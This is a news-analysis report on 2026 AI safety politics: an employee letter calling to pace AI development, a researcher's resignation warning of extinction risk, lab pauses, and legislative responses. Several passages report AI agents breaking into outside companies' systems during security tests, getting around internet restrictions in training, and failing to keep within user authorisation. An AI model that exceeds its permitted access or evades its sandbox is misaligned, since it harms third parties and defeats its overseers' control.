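The abilities of a new AI model led to federal restrictions that years of open letters had not brought about. On 7 April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this prompted the Trump administration to start deciding which models companies could release. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early summer Anthropic had to suspend two models for several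 weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

On 4 June Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. The call was consistent with the February policy, since Anthropic wanted governments and competitors to be able to stop together but would not promise to stop alone.

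On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its models at the end of the month. Critics, who had often had to argue from hypothetical examples, now had real ones. However, the agents had been trying to do well in security tests, and nothing suggested that they were trying to take over anything.

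### The request to pace the frontier

On 28 July employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking Washington for a way to slow AI. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web, and 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

The argument of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has four steps:

1. Leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.
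2. This could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it.
3. Society may therefore need the option to buy time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.
4. Nobody yet has the means to slow every leading developer at once.

The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Some news reports overstated the request. 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, said the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development.

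The third step of the argument is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two labs would most like to race while the other slows down. Its second choice is for both to slow down, its third is for both to race, and its last is to slow down alone. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that both slow down. A lab could escape the dilemma if it could check that its competitor had slowed down and could resume if the competitor cheated. Some experts told Nolan that a deal resembling nuclear arms control could provide such checks.

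The dilemma depends on how the labs rank the outcomes. A company that thought racing would probably end in catastrophe would not want to race even if its competitors stopped. One company can also slow down by itself, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training after the break-in. The signatories' claim is more convincing for a long slowdown, which would give competitors time to take customers and staff.

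Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed the letter but warned that a coordinated slowdown could break competition law, which normally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. Any agreement between companies would also have to cover China and developers whose models anyone can download. Axios adds that about 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown could hurt millions of investors.

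### The organisers and the signatories

Employees circulated the statement inside the companies before its release. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode the year before. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development.

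akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made on launch day, counted 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. So did several people who had objected to their companies' conduct before, including Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, and Joshua Achiam, who had criticised OpenAI's subpoenas.

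The table shows the researcher Andrew Trask's count from the evening of 28 July, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so they are rough and include people who do not work on AI models.

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
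| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

As with the pause letter of 2023, people signed for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared automated AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must slow the race in order to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

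Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, found the letter's wording too soft. The signatories began by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, shared some of Soares's concerns but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because a blunter statement would have attracted fewer and less senior people. The organisers of the extinction statement had made the same choice.

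Other critics doubted that the appeal would achieve anything. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* argued that government should have intervened before companies invested billions in a race, and said the signatories must know their appeal to Washington was futile. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) said that no earlier call to slow AI had made any difference. That is true of the 2023 call for a pause, but it is too sweeping given Britain's response that year.

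### When the employer agrees

Anthropic endorsed the statement the day it appeared and said its own research pointed to the same need. OpenAI said the world might have to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to help with work led by the US government. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

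"Right to Warn" asked its signatories' own companies for concessions, but the 2026 statement, signed by more than a thousand people, asked nothing of their employers. It therefore cannot show that staff forced managers to change course. Anthropic had made much the same proposal in June, and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had recently called for an international body to vet advanced models. If Washington builds the tools, it will be hard to separate the employees' influence from that of their chief executives, who could make the same request in private.

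The share of employees who signed was highest at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed, lower at OpenAI, whose chief executive did not, and lowest at Google, which did not endorse the statement. Employees may have found it easier to sign where their managers approved. But Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, so its share could have been highest even if managers had no influence. Nearly a quarter of the signatories at launch withheld their names, which suggests that some saw a risk in signing, whether from managers, colleagues or the public.

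A letter is weaker evidence of dissent when the signatories' employers agree with it, but it still has value. Chief scientists see systems that the public has not seen, so when those at competing companies agree that automated AI research may be close, governments learn something useful. That agreement could also attract investors, as critics said of the extinction statement. The signatories were asking for a power that could one day reduce their companies' profits, but only if it reduced their competitors' profits too.

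Critics can also quote the endorsements if either company later opposes a law to create such tools. That may not restrain the companies much, since OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047 after Altman had repeatedly called for regulation. The statement puts little pressure on the US government because it contains no deadline, budget or description of the tools, so officials could claim to have met the request by holding talks.

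A company that agrees with its worried employees can make it harder for them to ask for more, because it can cite the agreement as proof that it has listened. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic signed the statement in July and resigned six weeks later.

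## The September 2026 resignation that reached a mass audience, and how the companies responded

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced it on X that evening. Few people outside the labs had heard of him. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a *Wall Street Journal* profile republished by Hindustan Times, reports that he won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied at Cambridge and briefly traded commodities before joining OpenAI in 2023.

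Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. Other teams then train it to behave well. Will DePue, a former colleague, compared Coxon's job to building a brain and remembered him as a "normal researcher" with the usual concerns. A friend once urged Coxon to leave pretraining because it might endanger the world, but he stayed. He knew first-hand how models gain their abilities but did not specialise in controlling them.

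He had also spent little time at Anthropic. The Standard (2026), which carried an AFP interview, put it at "a few months". Two conservative sites differed, with RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) giving roughly four months and Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) less than two. He had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI, so he was in a better position to judge that company.

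### What Coxon claimed

Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, copied out the whole post that night. Coxon made five main claims:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic are racing to build a superintelligence that improves itself, and neither is acting responsibly.
2. Such systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and gain real power and resources.
3. The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and executives who sound calm in the press express fear in private.
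4. Many at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, but they think nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first.
5. A private company should not take this gamble on everyone's behalf.

He was hopeful about agreements between American labs, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made more likely. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and wrote that this might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Infostart's *Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői* (2026) reports that he told *The Wall Street Journal* that, in the most extreme scenarios, people could lose control by the end of 2027.

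Coxon said he was not a whistleblower, because he had revealed no company secrets. He said he was repeating in public what researchers discuss in private. His third claim was therefore the easiest to check, since his colleagues could say at once whether they held the beliefs he attributed to them, while nobody can yet confirm what a superintelligence would do.

### Support from Anthropic's own staff

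Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also supported Coxon, though he stressed that he was not speaking for the company. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and no reliable way to align them.

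Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the estimate of more than 10 per cent is Hubinger's own. Financial Express later attributed it to Anthropic, an easy mistake because Hubinger had written "we" in the sentence before. Hubinger also did not endorse Coxon's date. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036. Someone could accept Hubinger's figure and still think extinction by 2030 very unlikely.

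Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey in which AI researchers typically gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Neither question had a ten-year limit, so Hubinger was considerably more pessimistic than the typical respondent.

Lichtenberg names a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". But Benton had left Anthropic in late August for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and had been on the same Olympiad team as Coxon. The other two still worked at Anthropic, but both had chosen to work on safety and were probably more worried than most of their colleagues. They also could not confirm what Coxon said about OpenAI.

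Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is better evidence than his estimate. He was responsible for the work he was describing, and he had little to gain from admitting this while his employer was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took his post as a public relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". The marketing explanation is hard to reconcile with his telling future investors that the company does not know how to make its main product safe.

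### What the view counts measure

Lichtenberg compared the audience for Coxon's post with those of two earlier resignations, Jan Leike's from OpenAI and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic.

| Post | Views | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Not stated |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | 48 hours |
| Coxon, by 10 September 2026 | More than 100 million | About two days |
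| Coxon, by late September 2026 | More than 170 million | About two and a half weeks |

The last figure comes from Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Forlini's (2026) *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* already put the total above 150 million on the afternoon of 10 September, a few hours after Lichtenberg's article appeared.

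X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, even if the user scrolls past without reading it, and one person can add several views by seeing the post again. Lichtenberg overlooks this when he writes of "over 100 million accounts" as if each view were a different reader. X also decides which posts to recommend and may have changed how it does so between 2024 and 2026.

Even so, these problems don't explain the whole difference. Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's, and about 100 times as many as Sharma's over a similar period. There were also signs of an audience beyond X. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and an arts reporter asked Forlini what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Many more people evidently heard this warning, but the figures don't measure how many believed it.

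### Why this warning spread

The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* caused far less alarm than Coxon's post, even though chief scientists of competing labs had signed it and several of the suggested causes were already present. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face a week before the letter appeared, and Americans had turned against data centres in the spring.

The accidents still mattered. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Coxon told *Wired* the Hugging Face attack helped spur him to speak out. Forlini suggests that the attack also gave the public a tangible example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Leike had no such example in 2024, but the July letter's signatories had the same one as Coxon, so it cannot explain why he reached so many more people than they did.

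The same is true of anger about data centres, which Lichtenberg thinks prepared the public for Coxon. Lichtenberg notes that there was no comparable backlash to help Geoffrey Hinton's warning when he left Google in 2023. People who already distrust an industry may well be readier to believe the worst about it, but nobody has shown that the people who shared Coxon's post were the ones who objected to data centres.

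Confirmation by colleagues fits the comparison better. The July signatories had written only that a good future was "not guaranteed", while Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and gave a number. Hubinger was a senior colleague who was staying, and agreed with Coxon. A researcher who resigns may be bitter or mistaken, and the employer would normally be expected to say so. Axios describes the warning as much more explosive after Hubinger's reply, but Coxon's post was already spreading, so the reply cannot explain its first views.

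Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, the spread of a belief through repetition. In an information cascade, a related process, people stop relying on their own judgment and copy what others have visibly done. Either can begin almost by accident, for example when a few well-known accounts share one post and not another. That would explain why Leike's similar warning reached far fewer people. Willison noted that the software engineer Bryan Cantrill titled his response to Coxon *The contagion of fear*.

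This explanation would fit any post that became popular. To test it, researchers would need to know whether people who saw many copies of the post became more convinced than people who saw one, which view counts do not measure. The accidents and Hubinger's reply could also have started a cascade, so a cascade is not really an alternative to those causes.

The most plausible explanation is a combination of these influences. The accidents and the unpopularity of data centres made people receptive, Coxon used plainer language than the July signatories, and his colleagues made him hard to dismiss. Experienced campaigners also helped, and their involvement caused a separate dispute.

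### The dispute over professional help

Coxon gave *The Wall Street Journal* an interview that appeared with his resignation, so he had planned at least some publicity. Townhall reported that three prominent campaigners reposted him within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Coxon's account had hardly any followers before that evening, so somebody had probably told the three to expect the post.

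On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". He replied, "Not at all." He told *The Washington Post*, more narrowly, that he had not worked with any organisations to promote the announcement before posting it. The blogger Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, noted that this answer left out individuals and anything done after the post. RedState reports that Coxon acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post.

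On 24 September, Pirate Wires, a publication that covers technology and politics, reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon on media appearances. It based this on a 9 September email in which the firm tried to book an interview for him, and on the accounts of two unnamed people. Coxon was not on the firm's public list of clients, and neither he nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

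RedState and Asianet Newsable both repeated the findings of this one investigation, so their articles do not confirm it independently. RedState added that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If so, the firm knew about the announcement beforehand. Coxon told *The Wall Street Journal* that he had decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, so one of them could have told the firm.

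An email sent the day after the post is consistent with what Coxon told *The Washington Post* but, if Pirate Wires' sources are right, much harder to reconcile with his answer to Baier. This matters for his reputation for candour because he was accusing executives of saying one thing in public and another in private.

The firm probably did not cause most of the post's reach. Judging by Forlini's figure, nearly nine-tenths of the 170 million views came in the first two days, and interviews could account for only some of those. The firm also represented Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had never drawn an audience that large. Another client, Timnit Gebru, thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms, so the client list is poor evidence that the firm existed to spread fear of superintelligence.

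Some of Coxon's opponents called him a plant. Townhall pointed to a $20,000 scholarship he had received in 2022 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic. The scholarship does show that Coxon had connections to the movement that worries about AI catastrophe, which he did not hide, but it does not show that anyone paid him to resign. Townhall accepted that none of its findings necessarily disproved his claims. Coxon also said Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, which would be a strange message for the company to choose if it had planned the resignation to win favourable regulation.

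Early reports oversimplified his finances. Forlini credited him with giving up his Anthropic shares shortly before the company was due to go public. He made a real sacrifice by giving up the chance to own them, though RedState argued that he had nothing at stake because they had not vested. He kept his stake in OpenAI. At Stanford in November he called it "blood money" and explained that he liked money. Under pressure from online ridicule, he promised to give its full value to AI safety organisations, without naming any, but he had not yet done so.

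### Robinson, Irving and the scientists' paper

Two more former insiders published warnings on 3 October. One was David Robinson, who had spent over three years at OpenAI. He led transparency work on the safety team, oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches, and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this was no longer good enough, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

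Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He wanted labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He asked companies to bring in safety experts from such industries, and scientists to develop new ways to control autonomous AI systems.

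This criticism was more practical than Coxon's, and it came from someone who had worked on the procedures he was criticising. It would still be hard to tell when a company had addressed it, because Robinson wanted a change of culture more than any particular rule. The comparison with nuclear power and aviation also has a weakness, because engineers in those industries learned much of what they know from accidents, and Robinson thinks AI companies can no longer risk that kind of trial and error. Those engineers also understand their machines far better than AI researchers understand large models, which is presumably why he asked for new science as well.

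OpenAI replied that it did not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage. The company had already paused training and held models back by then, and it said it took such steps when it needed to slow down.

On the same day, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Resolution and formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in *Time* that recent warnings were "understating the severity of the situation". He put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. His figure is not directly comparable with Hubinger's because Irving said that people's actions over the next two to ten years would determine the outcome, but did not say that the deaths would happen within that time.

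Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also co-wrote the paper on automated AI research with Hinton, Bengio and others. Little in it could go viral, but other scientists could examine its calculations without trusting anyone's sense of the danger.

### Whether the odds mean anything

Financial Express reports the objection that such claims are unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. For a single estimate this is nearly true. If the catastrophe happened, nobody would be alive to count it as evidence for Hubinger's estimate. If nobody has died because of AI by 2036, that result would only slightly favour a sceptic. Hubinger gave it a probability of about 0.9, while a sceptic who put the risk at 0.01 per cent gave it 0.9999. The ratio is about 1.1 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

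The reasoning behind an estimate is easier to test than the estimate itself. Researchers can measure whether better software keeps speeding up AI research and whether experiments need ever more computing power, the two uncertainties the scientists emphasised in their paper. They can also watch whether models continue to break out of tests as developers improve the safeguards. Such results should raise or lower a reasonable person's estimate long before 2036. Hubinger could answer the objection by saying which results would change his estimate.

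Axios offers another defence, which is that nobody would fly if Boeing's head of safety told passengers that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Spread over ten years, Hubinger's figure is about 1 per cent a year. American nuclear regulators have long aimed for less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, so his figure is roughly a hundred times higher, for a far worse outcome.

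Engineers calculate the risk of a reactor meltdown from records of how often pumps, valves and operators fail. Researchers have no such records for superintelligence, and Axios notes that in a lab, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That makes the number less precise but not reassuring, since a regulator would not approve a reactor if an engineer admitted that he could not rule out a meltdown.

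Other critics thought the warning, even if sincere, was useless as guidance. Forlini complained that Coxon identified no project to stop, proposed no legislation and supplied no documents. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had disclosed no wrongdoing at either company.

These critics are right that he revealed no new facts about either lab. They are less fair about his proposals, since he had mentioned agreements between labs and a temporary ban on improving models. His demands later became clearer. In November he told AFP that "Anthropic should refuse to do RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and accused the company of planning to start as early as 2027.

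People who agree that the risk is high can also favour different policies. Coxon concluded that the labs should slow down. Pachocki was worried too, but Infostart reports that he argued people may need advanced AI to defend themselves against the dangers of other AI systems. Both could agree on a 10 per cent estimate and still disagree about whether continuing development would raise or lower the risk. A government choosing between these policies needs evidence about how much each would change the risk.

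Security specialists disagreed with the AI researchers. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had mostly been security failures, and that better security was a more attainable first step than alignment. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was less reassuring. She said that thousands of agents working together would eventually get through existing defences, which were developed against human attackers who, unlike agents, have to sleep.

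Anthropic's view had moved towards Coxon's. In July it attributed three break-ins by its models mainly to operational failures, because testers had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. In the week Coxon resigned, it disclosed a fourth and gave more weight to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Both explanations can be true. Better isolation would have prevented these break-ins, but a company that relies on isolation needs it to work every time.

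### What the companies did

Companies took several of the steps that people later associated with Coxon before he posted anything. The table gives the sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Action or promise |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | Action |
| August | Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and pauses some riskier training | Action |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a model much more powerful than Astra, its best public model | Action |
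| 6 September | Pachocki warns against continuing at full speed for much longer | Neither |
| **8 September** | **Coxon resigns** | |
| 9 September | Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's board | Action |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development and promises outside evaluators; Altman promises to match him | Promise |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a much broader pause | Action |
| 28 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved a model | Action |
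| November | Anthropic sells shares to the public | Action |

In August, after the break-ins, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Nolan reports that OpenAI then began training the more powerful model, and told reporters so on the day Coxon resigned. The slowdown lasted only weeks and ended before the public became alarmed.

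Pachocki's essay, *An Alien Mind*, also preceded Coxon's post, by two days, so the post cannot have prompted it. In the essay, Pachocki, who was still OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board came the day after the post, too soon for the company to have chosen him in response. He had once led alignment research at OpenAI, and he also joined the board's safety committee. He wrote that without better alignment he expected people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence. Critics had complained that OpenAI lost directors with safety experience in 2023, and his appointment restored some of that experience, though one director cannot stop a model alone.

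Coxon is more likely to have influenced Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, than any other company action. Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman agreed with the aim and pledged that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, while Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang opposed a broad slowdown. Huang praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

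Amodei's statement came four days after Coxon's resignation, and in it he said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed with him. Coxon had asked for coordination between labs, but not for outside evaluators. Other events are also strong candidates for what prompted the statement. Anthropic had called for a way to pause AI worldwide in June, Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July, and the company had just disclosed its fourth break-in. He had probably reached most of these views already, though Coxon may have led him to publish them sooner and certainly gave him a larger audience. A draft from before 8 September, if one exists, would show how much the resignation added.

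Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to stop unilaterally. Anthropic had dropped such a promise in February and did not restore it. Evaluators working inside a company could still be valuable, because they can examine models that the public has not seen. Their value depends largely on whether the company chooses them, what it lets them publish and whether it can remove them. On 3 October, Business Standard was still reporting that Anthropic would bring in evaluators.

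The New York legislator Alex Bores doubted that the labs' words matched their lobbying. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would have required outside audits. A company can prefer a voluntary arrangement without contradicting itself, but a law would still bind it after public attention had moved on. Axios also quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as admitting that the company had no formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents to the public, though the company said it was working on one.

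OpenAI's broader pause in late September had a more immediate cause than Coxon. The Press Trust of India, citing the company's report, traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would halt other training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools until it was confident in additional safeguards.

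Three days after that announcement, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised. A company had given up a product for a stated safety reason, which is more than any open letter had achieved. But the decision was based on a test result, and nothing suggests that Coxon's post influenced it, though the post may have made a release harder to defend. Gray Swan's tracker later included GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had not abandoned the series.

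In the second half of the year, OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic abilities. The testing may have moved elsewhere, as the superalignment team's work did when OpenAI closed that team in 2024. But a separate team has leaders who can object when others want to hurry, and those objections are easier to ignore once the team's members report to someone else.

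Anthropic's share sale in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard. Nolan had reported in September that the company was aiming for a mid-October sale at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. The warnings did not stop the sale, and the later date and lower valuation are not evidence that they put investors off, because market conditions could explain both.

Coxon spent the first day of trading outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, where protesters were demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. He said it was "really insane" that for-profit companies were building the technology. He would have liked to do safety research, but thought there was too little time for it to help and that only political action would slow the companies down.

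## Legislators and voters in autumn 2026

Three days after Jacob Coxon resigned, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action on AI. By December, Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI. Work on the main federal proposals had begun before the resignation. More than half of voters in November's election told pollsters that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, but that answer is weak evidence of how many feared extinction.

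### Reactions in Washington

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television on 9 September that he had read Coxon's whole thread and found it "highly concerning". International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) quotes him recalling that Elon Musk had told him a year earlier that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity. That summer Cruz had nonetheless cancelled a committee session on AI legislation to focus on child safety.

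Bernie Sanders said the people building the technology had now admitted that it could threaten humanity, and he promised a bill to ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for passing his existing bill to require a kill switch in AI systems. Because Lieu already wanted the bill passed, his citation is poor evidence that Coxon influenced him. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, made a newer request, for a special session of Congress on AI.

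Others were unmoved. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Donald Trump said he was not concerned about extinction and worried more about losing to China, according to *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* in The Indian Express. The House had only four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres.

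Sanders arranged a private, hour-long briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, notes that no one from an AI company spoke, whereas chief executives had dominated the first of Chuck Schumer's closed meetings in 2023. Sanders cited the attack as a reason for the briefing, so that accident probably mattered at least as much as the resignation.

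Hinton said legislators had "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that he called the attack a "little Chernobyl" and said development had to slow down. He gave Congress a deadline but no particular measure to adopt. The House left for its election recess the same week.

### Reactions in Britain

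On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Darren Jones, a former minister, wrote to Burnham and the head of the United Nations asking for a treaty on superintelligence.

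The warnings had a clearer effect on a House of Commons committee that was finishing an inquiry into AI and the economy. It invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to an urgent hearing on 13 October. Its chairman, Liam Byrne, wrote within weeks of the warnings that they had come from "industry leaders and whistleblowers" and had shown that British policy was not ready. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that the committee planned to ask about compulsory safety tests and incident reports. The inquiry began before the warnings, but they probably helped to add those subjects or make them more urgent.

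On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti calls it the first such bill in the world. Miotti runs ControlAI, which had been briefing British parliamentarians for more than a year. That campaign explains the bill far better than a post published the same evening.

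In early December Burnham read MPs a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He wanted international rules and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue them. LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* reports that his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "incredibly worried" about extinction. Narayan also argued that Britain must build more AI of its own. Burnham relied on his own officials' advice rather than on Coxon, but Britain had set up their institute around the 2023 summit, so earlier warnings had probably helped to create it.

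### Former employees before the New York City Council

Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, joined by video. In September Coxon had mostly described his colleagues' beliefs. He now gave the council his own estimate, that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

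OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to take part after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. Menin asked their representatives to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

Dwyer's answer set a stricter standard than Menin acknowledged. She said companies should not train a model unless they could make an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. A month earlier, her company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Taken literally, Dwyer's standard could rule out some of the models her company hopes to build. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives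 and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Menin also asked about an interview in which Sam Altman had said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. That attitude is hard to reconcile with Dwyer's standard unless Altman meant only smaller harms.

The council was considering four main measures. The city would have a kill switch for dangerous systems, and some systems would need independent approval before being used there. People harmed by AI could sue developers in certain circumstances. Whistleblowers would receive a share of the fines resulting from their reports, a reward the stalled federal whistleblower bill does not offer.

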